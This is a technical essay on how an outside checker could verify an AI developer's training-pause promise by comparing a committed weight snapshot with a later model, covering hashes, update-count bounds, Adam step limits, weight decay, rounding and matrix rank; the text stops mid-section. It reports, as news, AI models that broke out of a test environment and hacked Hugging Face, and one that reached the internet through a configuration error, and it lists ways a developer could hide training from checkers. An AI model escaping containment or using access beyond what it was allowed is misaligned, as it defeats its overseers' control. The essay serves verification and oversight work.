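# Estimating how much training separates a later AI model from a committed snapshot

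## What a committed snapshot proves, and what has to be estimated

AI developers sometimes promise to pause or limit a model's training. A developer can back such a promise by publishing a short fingerprint of the model's internal numbers on the day the promise begins. When the period ends, the developer presents its current model, and an outside party compares it with the original. If the numbers are identical, the comparison is quick. If they differ, someone has to estimate how much training separates the two models, mostly using linear algebra and what researchers know about how neural networks train.

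The developer trains the models, and the checker tests the developer's claims. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, assumes that the developer is a "covert adversary", meaning a party that may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still appear compliant. The assumption fits a pause promise well because, although most developers may be honest, a check that works only on honest ones is of little use.

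### Weights, batches and updates

A large language model turns text into numbers and then does arithmetic on them, mostly by multiplying matrices. The entries of those matrices are the model's weights. A big model has many billions of weights, which hold what it has learned. A snapshot is a full copy of the weights at one moment.

Training changes the weights in small steps. For each step, the training program takes a batch, which is a group of text passages or of the model's own scored attempts at tasks. It runs the model on the batch and measures the error as a single number, the loss. Then it computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Finally the optimizer, the rule that converts gradients into changes, moves all the weights at once. That single move is an update. With the simplest optimizer, plain gradient descent,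 it looks like this:

W(t+1) = W(t) − η · g(t)

Here W(t) is the weights after t updates, g(t) is the gradient from the current batch, and η is the learning rate, which scales how far each update moves the weights. Developers of large models mostly use more elaborate optimizers. Adam, a common one, uses running averages of past gradients to adjust the step for each weight separately. Many developers also add weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly towards zero at every update. With these refinements, each batch still shifts nearly every weight a little. Shavit describes large runs as thousands or millions of such updates, on hundreds or thousands of specialized chips, over weeks or months.

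### How a hash commitment works

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one bit of the file gives a string with no visible relation to the old one. Nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, and finding such a pair by blind search would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than anyone could feasibly make.

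This is enough to commit to a snapshot. The developer saves the snapshot as a file, computes its hash and publishes the hash with a date. The weights stay secret, because nobody can reconstruct a file of hundreds of gigabytes from a 64-character hash. Later the developer hands the file to the checker, who computes the hash again. If it matches, the checker knows that the developer had exactly this file on the day of publication and has not swapped it since. This depends on the difficulty of finding two files with the same hash, because the developer makes the files and could otherwise prepare an honest one and a flattering one in advance.

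If the later model's file has the committed hash, the file and every weight in it are unchanged. But the developer could still have trained a copy for a month and saved the result in another file, or committed to an old snapshot when it already had a newer one. Verifying a promise about all of a company's training therefore takes more than a matching hash for one file.

A hash that does not match gives even less information. One flipped bit changes about half of the hash's 256 bits, in no pattern, and so does six months of training. Cryptographers design hash functions this way because any resemblance between the hashes of similar files would leak information about the files. If a developer hashes every matrix separately, the checker can see which matrices changed but not by how much, and ordinary training changes nearly all of them anyway.

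Before estimation can begin, the developer has to open the snapshot, that is, let the checker compute on the actual weights of both models. This is a lot to ask, because the weights are the most expensive thing the company owns and a thief needs little else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says independent auditors of AI companies should see non-public information, including model internals, training processes and compute allocation. It suggests protecting this information by, for example, sharing some material on site, with part of the audit team, under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

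### Harmless reasons for a changed hash

Many things can change a hash without the developer having broken a promise. The most trivial is file format. Two programs can store the same weights in a different order, split them over a different number of files, or add a header with the date, and any of these changes the hash. The developer and checker can avoid this by agreeing on a layout beforehand and hashing only the weights in that layout.

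Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, say 8 or 4 instead of 16, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. The rounding changes almost every weight slightly, even though no training has taken place. If the developer discloses the exact rounding procedure, the checker can apply it to the snapshot and see whether the result's hash matches the later model's.

A developer may also declare a safety patch, a short round of extra training that teaches the model, for instance, to refuse a newly discovered type of harmful request. This is still training, and it changes the weights. A developer that promises a pause will probably want to reserve the right to do it, and the public may want that too. A promise never to change any weight would be easy to check by hash, but it would oblige the developer to keep a model with a known vulnerability in service for months.

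A promise that permits small changes has to include a figure for "small". The checker then has to determine whether the developer made only the few hundred updates it declared, or many thousands more under the same label. If the developer kept good records, the checker can repeat the declared patch and compare the result with the later model. Otherwise, the checker has only the two sets of weights.

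### The problem stated formally

Call the snapshot W0 and the later model W1. The checker holds both and can subtract one from the other, matrix by matrix, to get the delta. Between W0 and W1 lies a training history that the checker did not see, with an unknown number of updates N and an unknown amount of compute C, the total number of arithmetic operations spent, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). Many different histories could lead from W0 to W1. Let H be the set of all the histories that fit the evidence. Then:

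- L is a lower bound on N if N ≥ L in every history in H: "at least this much training happened".
- U is an upper bound on N if N ≤ U in every history in H: "no more than this much happened".

Bounds on C work the same way.

Suppose the developer promises to make at most A updates during the pause. If the checker can show that L is greater than A, the developer broke the promise. If the checker can show that U is no greater than A, the developer kept it. Otherwise, the question stays open. For example, if the allowance is 1,000 updates and the checker establishes that at least 200 took place, the result is correct but nearly useless, because the true number could be 200 or 200,000. A lower bound can reveal a violation, but only an upper bound can show that the developer complied, which is the reassurance a pause promise is meant to give other people.

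Unfortunately, the weights give a lower bound on the amount of training much more readily than an upper bound. At a given learning rate, one update can move the weights only so far, so a wide gap between W0 and W1 requires many updates. Even this argument needs an assumption about the largest step the developer could have taken. A narrow gap doesn't show that there was little training, because the weights can move away and come back. The developer can also choose a tiny learning rate, or add a penalty to the loss that keeps the weights near the snapshot while the model goes on learning.

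Shavit's covert adversary makes this worse, because such a developer will pick whichever training history leaves the smallest trace. Knowing that an ordinary run of 50,000 updates usually produces a larger gap than the observed one therefore doesn't help the checker much. To get an upper bound, the checker would have to show that no run of that length, however odd, could have ended at W1.

If the checker knows how many chips the developer has, the date on the commitment puts a ceiling on the compute used since then, equal to the number of chips times their peak speed times the time elapsed. But 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in two weeks. That ceiling is too high to distinguish a safety patch from a serious training run, and it assumes that the checker has counted all the chips.

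### Updates, tokens and compute

The amount of training a model has had can be measured in at least three ways: the number of times the optimizer updated the weights, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processed, and the compute, or amount of arithmetic, used.

Two runs can match on one measure of training, such as the number of updates, and differ hugely on another, such as compute. A run of 10,000 updates with a million tokens in each batch uses 10 billion tokens. With batches ten times as large, the same number of updates uses 100 billion tokens and, on the same model, roughly ten times the compute. A model with ten times as many weights also needs roughly ten times the compute for the same updates and tokens, at least if it uses all its weights on every token. Some compute never goes into an update. In reinforcement learning (RL), where a model attempts tasks and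 training rewards the better attempts, the developer uses a good deal of compute to generate the attempts. The developer may also abandon a run halfway, in which case none of that run's compute goes into any model it later presents.

The delta reflects training updates, but policy proposals usually concern compute. Shavit lists total training compute first among the properties a verifier could determine, because it has proven to be an indicator of a model's capabilities. Even if a checker could prove that N was at most 1,000 updates, the developer could have used enormous batches, so the proof would limit compute only if the checker could also limit the compute used for each update.

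### OpenAI's partial pause in 2026

One real case began in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it hardened its research systems, and that its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

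OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations during the pause, partly to gather evidence that the large run would be safe. Some training of Astra, the unreleased model whose hacking ability had worried the company, met the new security rules and went ahead, while many other Astra workloads waited. Other research and work on customer products also continued, according to Forlini. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the pause as covering "certain frontier training" and reported that the large RL run had restarted on August 28, though the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

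Outsiders could check almost none of this. In the August text, OpenAI gives no start or end date for the two weeks, mentions no hash or snapshot, and names no outside body that confirmed the pause, though it says it intends to involve external organizations as its approach develops. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that online commenters asked what evidence they could see beyond the company's own judgment. It also noted that from outside it is hard to tell a safety pause from a training run that was going badly.

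A hash commitment would have helped a bit if OpenAI had published one in time. OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense, so a hash published with the announcement would have fixed the weights only after the pause. A hash published on the first day and opened to a checker on the last could have shown whether one particular model's weights had changed. It could not have covered the smaller runs, whose size OpenAI didn't give. Compute is also an imprecise measure of training here, because OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring systems add roughly 20% to the inference compute they monitor, and monitoring doesn't change any weights.

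OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Beijing business daily's report, says that the pause covered training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the newest models and did not affect public products. It also says that OpenAI would begin a new run instead of restarting the one in which the escape took place. This is a real example of the abandoned run described earlier, because comparing a snapshot with a later model cannot show how much compute OpenAI used on it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1 and that OpenAI disclosed this on October 23, about three weeks later.

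The next slowdown was at Anthropic, a rival developer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale internal research continued here too. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The newsletter's writer still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned one of more than a month in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

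That is a reasonable argument for some kind of delay, but comparing weights could add little to it. A new base model normally starts from random numbers, so there was no trained snapshot of it to commit to on the day the delay began. The method suits the OpenAI case in August better, because those models already existed and the open question was how much further the company had trained them.

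## How far weights move as updates accumulate

The size of the weight delta is the simplest thing a checker can compute from a snapshot and a later model. To convert it into a number of updates, the checker has to know how far one update can move the weights and how much of that movement later updates undo.

### The step-length inequality

Write s(t) for the change that update number t makes to the weights. After N updates, the delta is the sum of those changes:

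W1 − W0 = s(1) + s(2) + … + s(N)

The length of the delta, written ‖W1 − W0‖, is the ordinary distance formula applied to billions of numbers: square every entry, add the squares and take the square root. Someone who takes N steps can't end up farther from the start than the N steps laid end to end, and the same holds in a space with billions of dimensions. If S is the longest step that any update could have taken, then

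‖W1 − W0‖ ≤ N · S, and therefore N ≥ ‖W1 − W0‖ / S

This is a lower bound in the strict sense. It holds for any training data, any batch size and any loss.

S is hard to establish because the two weight files don't contain it, and a developer with something to hide has a reason to overstate it, since a larger S makes the bound smaller. The arithmetic alone would let a developer claim that it took one giant step, but in practice large steps wreck a model. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that their RL runs became unstable at learning rates above about 5 × 10^-6. That would give a checker good reason to doubt a claimed learning rate of 10^-2, but the finding comes from small models and one RL algorithm, so it proves nothing about a different setup. A learning rate that the developer recorded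 at the time, in a form it can't alter later, would be a better source for S.

The bound also counts only optimizer updates. A developer can move the weights any distance in a single operation by averaging two models or adding another model's delta to the snapshot. The count would then omit the updates that produced the other model.

The same inequality applies to each weight separately, which is useful because some optimizers limit how far a single weight can move in one update. The checker can then use the weight that moved furthest. If most weights moved by about 0.001 but a few moved by 0.01, those few give an equally valid bound that is ten times as high.

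An upper bound on the amount of training would instead require every update to move the weights at least some minimum distance further from the snapshot. Training doesn't guarantee this, because steps can be tiny or cancel out. A trusted record of the learning rate would rule out tiny steps but not cancellation, which is common because different batches often pull a weight in opposite directions.

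A small change in weights can have a large effect on a model's outputs. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) compared released checkpoints of Olmo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and expressed each delta's length as a fraction of the length of the starting weights. Two long stretches of pretraining moved the weights by 37% to 38%. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, moved them by 15% to 16%. Five RL runs that started from the pretrained model moved them by 0.06% to 0.15%. Yet the RL directions that Shiromani measured changed the model's outputs roughly 400 to 1,500 times as much as random changes of the same length. RL is the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August.

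### The largest step Adam can take

With plain gradient descent, a step is proportional to the gradient, so it has no fixed limit unless the developer also caps the gradient's size. Adam is different. For each weight it keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of recent squared gradients. The update is

step = η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every gradient were a thousand times larger, m̂ and √v̂ would be too, and the step would stay almost the same. The learning rate η therefore sets the size of the step, whatever the scale of the gradients.

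*Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014), the paper that introduced the optimizer, gives limits on this step assuming ε is zero. A positive ε only makes the step smaller. The limits depend on β1 and β2, which control how slowly the averages forget old gradients. If 1 − β1 is larger than √(1 − β2), the limit is η · (1 − β1) / √(1 − β2), where η is the learning rate. Otherwise it is η. With the default values of 0.9 and 0.999, the limit is about 3.16 learning rates. Kingma and Ba add that a weight reaches this limit only when its gradient was zero at every earlier update, and that the step is more commonly about one learning rate.

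A checker shouldn't use 3.16 as the cap, however, because it isn't the true maximum. Suppose a weight has had zero gradients for a very long time and then receives a gradient of 1 at every update. After the first such gradient the ratio m̂/√v̂ is 3.16, as Kingma and Ba calculated. But m responds within about ten updates while v takes about a thousand. After twelve updates m has risen to 0.72 and √v only to 0.11, so the ratio is about 6.6. Miahi and Belilovsky ran nearly this sequence, with 100,000 near-zero gradients in front, and found a peak of 6.57. They also derived the exact maximum over all possible gradient histories:

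largest step = η · (1 − β1) / √((1 − β2) · (1 − β1²/β2))

With Adam's default settings, the largest step a weight can take in one update is 7.27 learning rates, which requires a gradient that grows by about 11% at every update. With β2 = 0.95, the value Miahi and Belilovsky list for Llama 2 and 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2, the maximum is 1.16 learning rates. They expect steps to stay near one learning rate in ordinary training, though they haven't measured this directly during a run.

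The popular variant AdamW adds weight decay as a separate term, which moves a weight w by up to another η · λ · |w|, where λ is the decay setting. For a weight of 0.01 and a decay of 0.1, that is a thousandth of a learning rate, so the checker can add it to the cap with little effect. The cap depends on which optimizer the developer used. Lion, for example, moves every weight by exactly one learning rate per update, apart from weight decay.

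### One distance, several counts

Suppose the developer used a learning rate of 10^-5 and a typical weight moved by 10^-3, which is 100 times the learning rate. How many updates does that represent?

| Assumption about each update | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| Exact maximum for default Adam, from Miahi and Belilovsky | 14 |
| Limit for default Adam, from Kingma and Ba | 32 |
| Exact maximum for Adam with β2 = 0.95 | 86 |
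| One learning rate per update, always in the same direction | 100 |
| One learning rate per update, in random directions | 10,000 |

The last row is a random walk, in which each step goes up or down at random. Each step of size η adds η² to the expected squared distance, so after N steps it is N · η², and the typical distance is η · √N. A weight needs about 100² = 10,000 steps to get 100 learning rates away.

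Adam's averaging makes neighbouring steps similar, but if the gradients are pure noise, the distance over a long run is still about η · √N. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) showed in *Rotational Equilibrium* that with β1 = 0.9, each update then moves a weight by only about 0.23 learning rates. This is offset because each gradient keeps moving the weight in the same direction over many updates, by about one learning rate in total.

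Only the counts at the top of the table are bounds. If the developer used default Adam at this learning rate, at least 14 updates took place. The 10,000 figure is a reasonable guess for a typical run, and the true number could be lower or far higher. If a pause allows 1,000 updates, the checker can't show a violation here even if the developer made 10,000.

The checker can set a higher minimum number of updates if it knows that Adam started fresh at the snapshot. Because Adam corrects for averages that start at zero, its first step is then at most one learning rate, and the exact formula limits the fourteenth to about 1.1. Adding up these limits shows that a fresh Adam needs about 70 updates, rather than 14, to move a weight by 100 learning rates. But the running averages aren't part of the weights, so a developer could carry them over from earlier training, or invent them, without changing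 the hash of the weights. To make the higher minimum usable, the developer would have to publish a hash of the optimizer's internal state along with the snapshot's.

### Logarithmic growth in image classifiers

An influential early study, *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017), suggested that weights move far more slowly than a random walk would. The networks were image classifiers, mostly one called ResNet44, trained using gradient descent with momentum, which also averages recent gradients. In the early phase of training, when the learning rate is high, the distance between the weights and their random starting values grew with the logarithm of the number of updates, so going from 1,000 updates to 10,000 added about as much distance as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

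To explain this, they borrowed a model from physics in which a particle wanders over rough terrain. On flat ground, the particle's distance from the start would grow with the square root of time. On rough terrain, it must cross barriers that get higher the farther it goes, and the time to cross one grows exponentially with its height. By this argument, travelling a distance d takes "about exp(d)" iterations.

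A logarithmic law would make a checker's estimate very sensitive to errors in the distance. Suppose distance = b · ln N, where N is the number of updates and b is a constant that depends on the training setup. The checker then has to compute N = exp(distance / b), so a percentage error in the distance becomes the same percentage error in the exponent. If the true number of updates is 100,000, the exponent should be 11.5. A distance 10% too low gives an exponent of 10.4, or about 32,000 updates, and a distance 10% too high gives 12.7, or about 316,000. With a square-root law, the same 10% errors would give a range of 81,000 to 121,000.

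A checker with both sets of weights can measure the distance exactly. The error comes from b, which the checker has to take from other training runs. Hoffer and colleagues found that the slope depended on the batch size and was largest at 128 images. In plain gradient descent, the random part of a step is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so a developer can also shorten its steps by using bigger batches.

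The distance also depends on the training data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, trained small networks on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. The distance from the starting weights grew with the size of the training set, roughly as its 0.25 to 0.4 power. It also grew when they replaced some of the labels with random ones, which the networks had to memorize. Two runs of the same length can therefore end at quite different distances if one has harder data to learn.

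None of this work matches the situation in a pause. These networks started from random weights, while a checker works from a snapshot that has already had a lot of training.

### What language-model checkpoints show

More recent measurements on language models don't support the logarithmic law for a model that is already trained. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) used Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints every 1,000 updates. They followed five model sizes for 10,000 updates, starting from the checkpoint at update 120,000. Squared distance grew as the number of updates raised to a power, which was 1.1 for the smallest model and between 0.83 and 0.92 for the other four. This is close to a random walk, which has a power of 1, and is much better for the checker than logarithmic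 growth.

*Almost Bayesian* (2025) reports that weights in small language models and image models move away from their starting point somewhat more slowly than in a random walk. It also finds that the same theory fits pretrained language models whose training continued on their original data. In Shiromani's pretraining measurements, distance grew as the 0.35 to 0.42 power of the number of updates, where a random walk would have given 0.5. Over stretches of more than 400,000 updates in Olmo-3, distance instead grew in direct proportion to the number of updates. Shiromani attributes the change to the early part of the run, when the learning rate was high.

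Under power laws like these, a 10% error in distance leads to an error of roughly 20% to 30% in the number of updates, but only if the checker knows the right curve. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) shows how much the curve can change even within one training run. OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model for writing code, trained at a constant learning rate η of 3 × 10^-4. Wilam measured how far three weight matrices in one layer moved between checkpoints and compared this with η · √N, the distance a free random walk would cover in N updates. Over 1,000 updates, the matrices moved 0.51 to 0.67 of that distance. Over 20,000 to 30,000 updates, they moved 0.65 of it early in training and only 0.30 late in training, because the steps partly cancelled each other and did so more as training went on.

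A checker who assumed a free random walk would badly undercount the updates. Distance in a random walk grows with the square root of the number of updates, so if the weights move only 0.30 times as far as the walk predicts, the estimate is 0.09 times the true count. A stretch of 25,000 late updates would look like about 2,250. In the worked example above, the estimate of 10,000 updates would become about 111,000 if the weights moved as they did late in OpenCoder's training. The error favours a developer that wants its training to look short. Wilam measured only one layer of one model, so the exact factors may not carry over.

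Why do the steps cancel more as training goes on? One explanation is that the loss holds the weights in place. Shiromani describes a simple model of this, in which training has roughly settled near a minimum of the loss and the noise from the batches keeps shaking the weights. Along a direction with curvature F (how sharply the loss rises if the weights move that way), the expected squared movement after w updates is

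(η / B) · (1 − e^(−η·w·F))

where B is the batch size. For small w, this grows in proportion to w, as in a random walk. For large w, the exponential vanishes and the movement levels off at η / B, which doesn't contain w at all. Once that happens in a given direction, 10,000 updates and a million updates leave the same expected distance. Steep directions level off early and flat ones keep drifting for much longer, so the total distance keeps growing, but slowly. The model assumes plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate, and Shiromani notes that it doesn't fully explain the slow growth in the measurements.

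Distance is much more informative when the checker knows the full training recipe. Shiromani tested this on OLMo-2-1B, another open model, whose developer had released the weights from before and after a fine-tuning stage of 2,955 updates on pairs of better and worse answers. Shiromani repeated the stage twice from the same starting weights with the published recipe, each time with the data in a different order. The repeats moved the weights by 0.0859% and 0.0855% of their length, and the released model had moved by 0.0852%. A repeat run can therefore test a developer's claim about its recipe and number of updates, because it predicts the distance to within about 1%. If the distance is clearly off, the recipe or the count is wrong. A match shows only that the claimed history is possible, since a different recipe could end at the same distance.

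The same stage shows how weak the lower bound on the number of updates is when the recipe is unknown. If the typical weight in OLMo-2-1B is about 0.02, in line with the small models Miahi and Belilovsky measured, then a typical weight moved by about 1.7 × 10^-5. The learning rate peaked at 2.5 × 10^-6, so steps of one full learning rate in a constant direction would have covered that distance in about seven updates, but the stage took 2,955. The weight size is a guess, but even if it were ten times as large, the bound would be only about 70. Using the weight that moved furthest would give a somewhat higher bound.

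The pretraining results may also be a poor guide to RL. Shiromani cites work that found nearly linear dynamics in RL training. If that holds generally, distance would grow in proportion to the number of updates at a fixed learning rate. The distance would then be easier to interpret, but the learning rate would still have to be obtained from a source other than the weights.

A model's behaviour seems to be a less precise guide than its weights to how many updates it has had. Over the same stretch of Pythia's training, Kishino and colleagues also measured how much the models' probabilities for 10,000 texts had changed. The change grew only as the 0.15 to 0.33 power of the number of updates. At a power of 0.2, a 10% error in measuring the change could put the estimate for 100,000 updates anywhere from 59,000 to 161,000.

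The length of the delta also leaves out most of the information in it, including the spectrum, which researchers have used to estimate how many examples went into some LoRA fine-tunes. Two endpoints give only one point on the growth curve, but a developer that kept intermediate checkpoints could show the whole curve.

### Weight decay as a clock

Weight decay looks like a way around the problem of cancellation. At every update, AdamW multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ before adding the gradient's contribution. After N updates at a constant learning rate:

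W1 = (1 − ηλ)^N · W0 + (all the gradient steps, each shrunk by the later decay)

With a learning rate of 10^-4 and a weight decay of 0.1, each update shrinks the old weights by one part in 100,000. The snapshot's direct contribution falls to about 90% after 10,000 updates and about 37% after 100,000. That contribution shrinks with every update, even when the gradient steps cancel each other out. If the checker could measure it, the resulting count would include those updates, as an upper bound requires.

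To estimate the number of updates N, the checker could fit the later model as a multiple c of the snapshot plus a remainder. If c were 0.905 and ηλ were 10⁻⁵, N would be −ln(0.905) / (ηλ), or about 10,000. This works only if the gradient steps are independent of the snapshot's weights, and in a trained model they depend heavily on those weights.

The simplest version of the reading uses the length of the weights, on the theory that a model under decay should get shorter. Kosson and colleagues explain why it doesn't have to. A gradient step is often roughly at right angles to the current weights, and a step at right angles makes the weights longer, by Pythagoras' theorem. For the C weights feeding one neuron, their model gives

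expected new length² = (1 − ηλ)² · (old length²) + η² · C

Decay shrinks the length in proportion to its current value, while the growth term stays the same size. The length stops changing when the two balance, which Kosson and colleagues call equilibrium. The equilibrium length is about √(η / 2λ) per weight. For a learning rate η of 10^-4 and a decay λ of 0.1, this is 0.022, not far from the median weight sizes of 0.010 to 0.018 that Miahi and Belilovsky found in five released models. At equilibrium the neuron's weights keep changing direction, but their length is the same after 1,000 updates as after 100,000. Before equilibrium the length can even increase. In OpenCoder, the three matrices Wilam measured grew by 81% to 89% over pretraining, so a method that assumed weights shrink with training would have put the snapshots in the wrong order.

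Fitting the multiple c is more careful because it uses only how much of the old weights remains. In Kosson and colleagues' model the gradients are pure noise, and c would shrink at the predicted rate, but real gradients also contain a signal. Suppose the loss is lowest when a certain weight is near 0.015. Decay pulls the weight down slightly, the loss rises, and the next gradients push it back up. On average the gradient steps cancel the decay, so the weight is still near 0.015 after 100,000 updates and c stays near 1. The clock then reads far too low. It can also read too high if new training data pushes many weights towards zero or past it, so its reading is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

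Even a perfect measurement of how much weight decay has shrunk the old weights would give only the product of the learning rate, the decay setting and the number of updates. A developer that halves its learning rate can make twice as many updates for the same shrinkage, and one that sets the decay to zero can make any number of updates without causing any. Miahi and Belilovsky set it to zero in their RL experiments, so this would hardly look suspicious. Short fine-tuning runs are also hard to detect this way, because 1,000 updates with a learning rate of 10^-5 and a decay of 0.1 shrink the old weights by only 0.1%.

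A few weights may give a clearer estimate of how much training has occurred. Language models have a row of weights for each token in their vocabulary. If a token never appears in the training data, and the model uses separate weights for reading and writing tokens, the reading row for that token gets no gradient. Only weight decay changes it, so it shrinks by exactly the expected factor. The checker could compare these rows in the snapshot and the later model. But many developers don't apply decay to such rows, and a dishonest one could copy the old rows back in without hurting the model's performance.

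### Rounding

Computers store weights with limited precision, which the discussion so far has ignored. A common format, bfloat16, uses 16 bits per number, 7 of them for the binary digits after the leading 1. This gives 128 evenly spaced values from each power of two up to the next. A weight near 0.01 lies between 2^-7 and 2^-6, where neighbouring values are 2^-14 apart, or about 6 × 10^-5.

An update of 10^-6 is about 1/60 of that gap. If the exact weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two rounding boundaries, the update has about a 1 in 60 chance of pushing it across one. So an update that moves every weight by 10^-6 changes only about 1.6% of the stored values near 0.01.

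Developers often keep a more precise master copy, with 32 bits per weight, and round it to bfloat16 to run the model. Small changes add up in the master copy until the rounded value changes. Miahi and Belilovsky measured this in RL on five open models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, at a learning rate of 3 × 10^-6. About 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same from one update to the next, and every update left more than 98% unchanged. Almost all the gradients were nonzero, so the model was still learning at every step. They estimate that a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 updates in the same direction to move from the middle of its rounding interval into the next one. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), which is about the overhead of copying weights between computers during RL, also reports that about 99% of rounded weights stay the same, and notes that the underlying 32-bit update can still change nearly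 every weight.

The share of unchanged weights falls over a training run, but it can stay high. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared models before and after complete training stages and found that RL left 36% to 92% of the bfloat16 weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. In the OLMo-2-1B stage that Shiromani repeated, 47.9% of the stored weights were identical after 2,955 updates, so a model can go through substantial training with about half its stored weights unchanged.

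The effect is stronger if the developer trains directly in bfloat16 without a master copy, because small updates round away to nothing instead of adding up. Shiromani trained a small Qwen model this way for 600 updates. At a learning rate of 5 × 10^-7, 99% of the weights were too large for an update ever to move them. At 5 × 10^-6 it was about 90%, and at 5 × 10^-5 between 36% and 46%. The same recipe with a 32-bit master copy moved the model 1.5 to 14 times as far at the two lower rates. Training without a master copy probably teaches the model less, but the developer has still used the compute for every update.

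Rounding also weakens the lower bound. Each stored value can be off by up to half a gap, so the difference between two stored values can be off by a full gap. If a stored weight near 0.01 has moved by one gap, a single tiny update could have caused it, so only movement beyond the first gap counts toward the bound. At a learning rate of 3 × 10^-6 and Adam's limit of 1.16 learning rates per update, each further gap needs at least 17 or 18 updates.

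The developer can remove most of this uncertainty by hashing the 32-bit master copy at the start of the pause and revealing it at the end, together with the later model's master copy. These files are twice as large as the bfloat16 versions and the developer may not plan to keep them, so the agreement has to name them before the pause begins.

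## What the rank and spectrum of the difference reveal

The length of the delta summarizes the change in each weight matrix as one number. A checker with both models can also see whether training changed the matrix in a few directions or in thousands. The standard tool is the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple matrices, each a column times a row times a strength. The strengths are called singular values, their list is the spectrum, and the number of nonzero ones is the rank. The squared singular values add up to the squared length of the matrix, so the spectrum gives the length as well as how the change is spread across directions.

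For one simple kind of training, a checker can estimate the amount of training data by counting the directions in which the weights changed, but only for very small amounts of data. The method rests on the intuition that more data should push the weights in more directions.

### Each token adds at most one direction

A weight matrix W turns each token's input vector x into an output vector y = Wx. For one token, let uᵢ be the rate at which the loss rises as output i increases. The weight in row i and column j affects only output i, in proportion to input j, so its gradient is uᵢ · xⱼ. The gradient for the whole matrix is therefore the column u times the row x. If u is (2, −1) and x is (3, 5), the gradient has the rows (6, 10) and (−3, −5). Every row is a multiple of x, so the gradient has rank one.

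A batch of b tokens adds up b of these matrices, and a sum of b rank-one matrices has rank at most b. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, write the same thing in matrix form, with the gradient as the matrix of output gradients times the transposed matrix of inputs. Under plain gradient descent, the delta is a weighted sum of the gradients from all the updates. If the developer trained on T tokens in total, then

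rank(W1 − W0) ≤ T, and therefore T ≥ rank(W1 − W0)

This is a true lower bound on the number of tokens, and unlike the step-length inequality it needs no assumption about the learning rate. It still holds with momentum, which only re-weights the same gradients. It does not hold with weight decay, which subtracts a fraction of the old weights, because those weights usually have full rank.

The bound is also nearly useless for a large model. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, a size that Llama 2 7B uses, can't have a rank above 4,096, and 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words, are enough to reach that limit. The most a checker can conclude from the rank is therefore that the developer trained on at least 4,096 tokens, which is about 0.4% of a single million-token batch. A run on 5,000 tokens and a run on 5 trillion can produce differences of the same rank.

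A low-rank difference doesn't imply training on few tokens either, because different tokens can push a matrix in similar directions. *Rank-Efficient LoRA via Joint Tangent-Space Optimization under Isotropic Curvature* (2026) measured the first gradient of several models, from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA-2-7B. In all of them, a few directions out of thousands possible accounted for most of the gradient's squared length.

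Rounding to bfloat16 has the opposite effect and inflates the rank, because a matrix of irregular rounding errors has full rank. Software therefore ignores singular values below a threshold, and the rank it reports depends partly on that threshold. *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning methods, explains that PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, by default multiplies the longer side of the matrix by the largest singular value and the precision of the number format. The paper raises this threshold tenfold to be safe. For the matrix above, at 32-bit precision, the raised threshold excludes everything weaker than about 1.3% of the strongest direction.

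### Why Adam breaks the link

Adam scales each weight's step separately, so the first update after a fresh start moves every weight by about one learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient, in the direction set by the gradient's sign.

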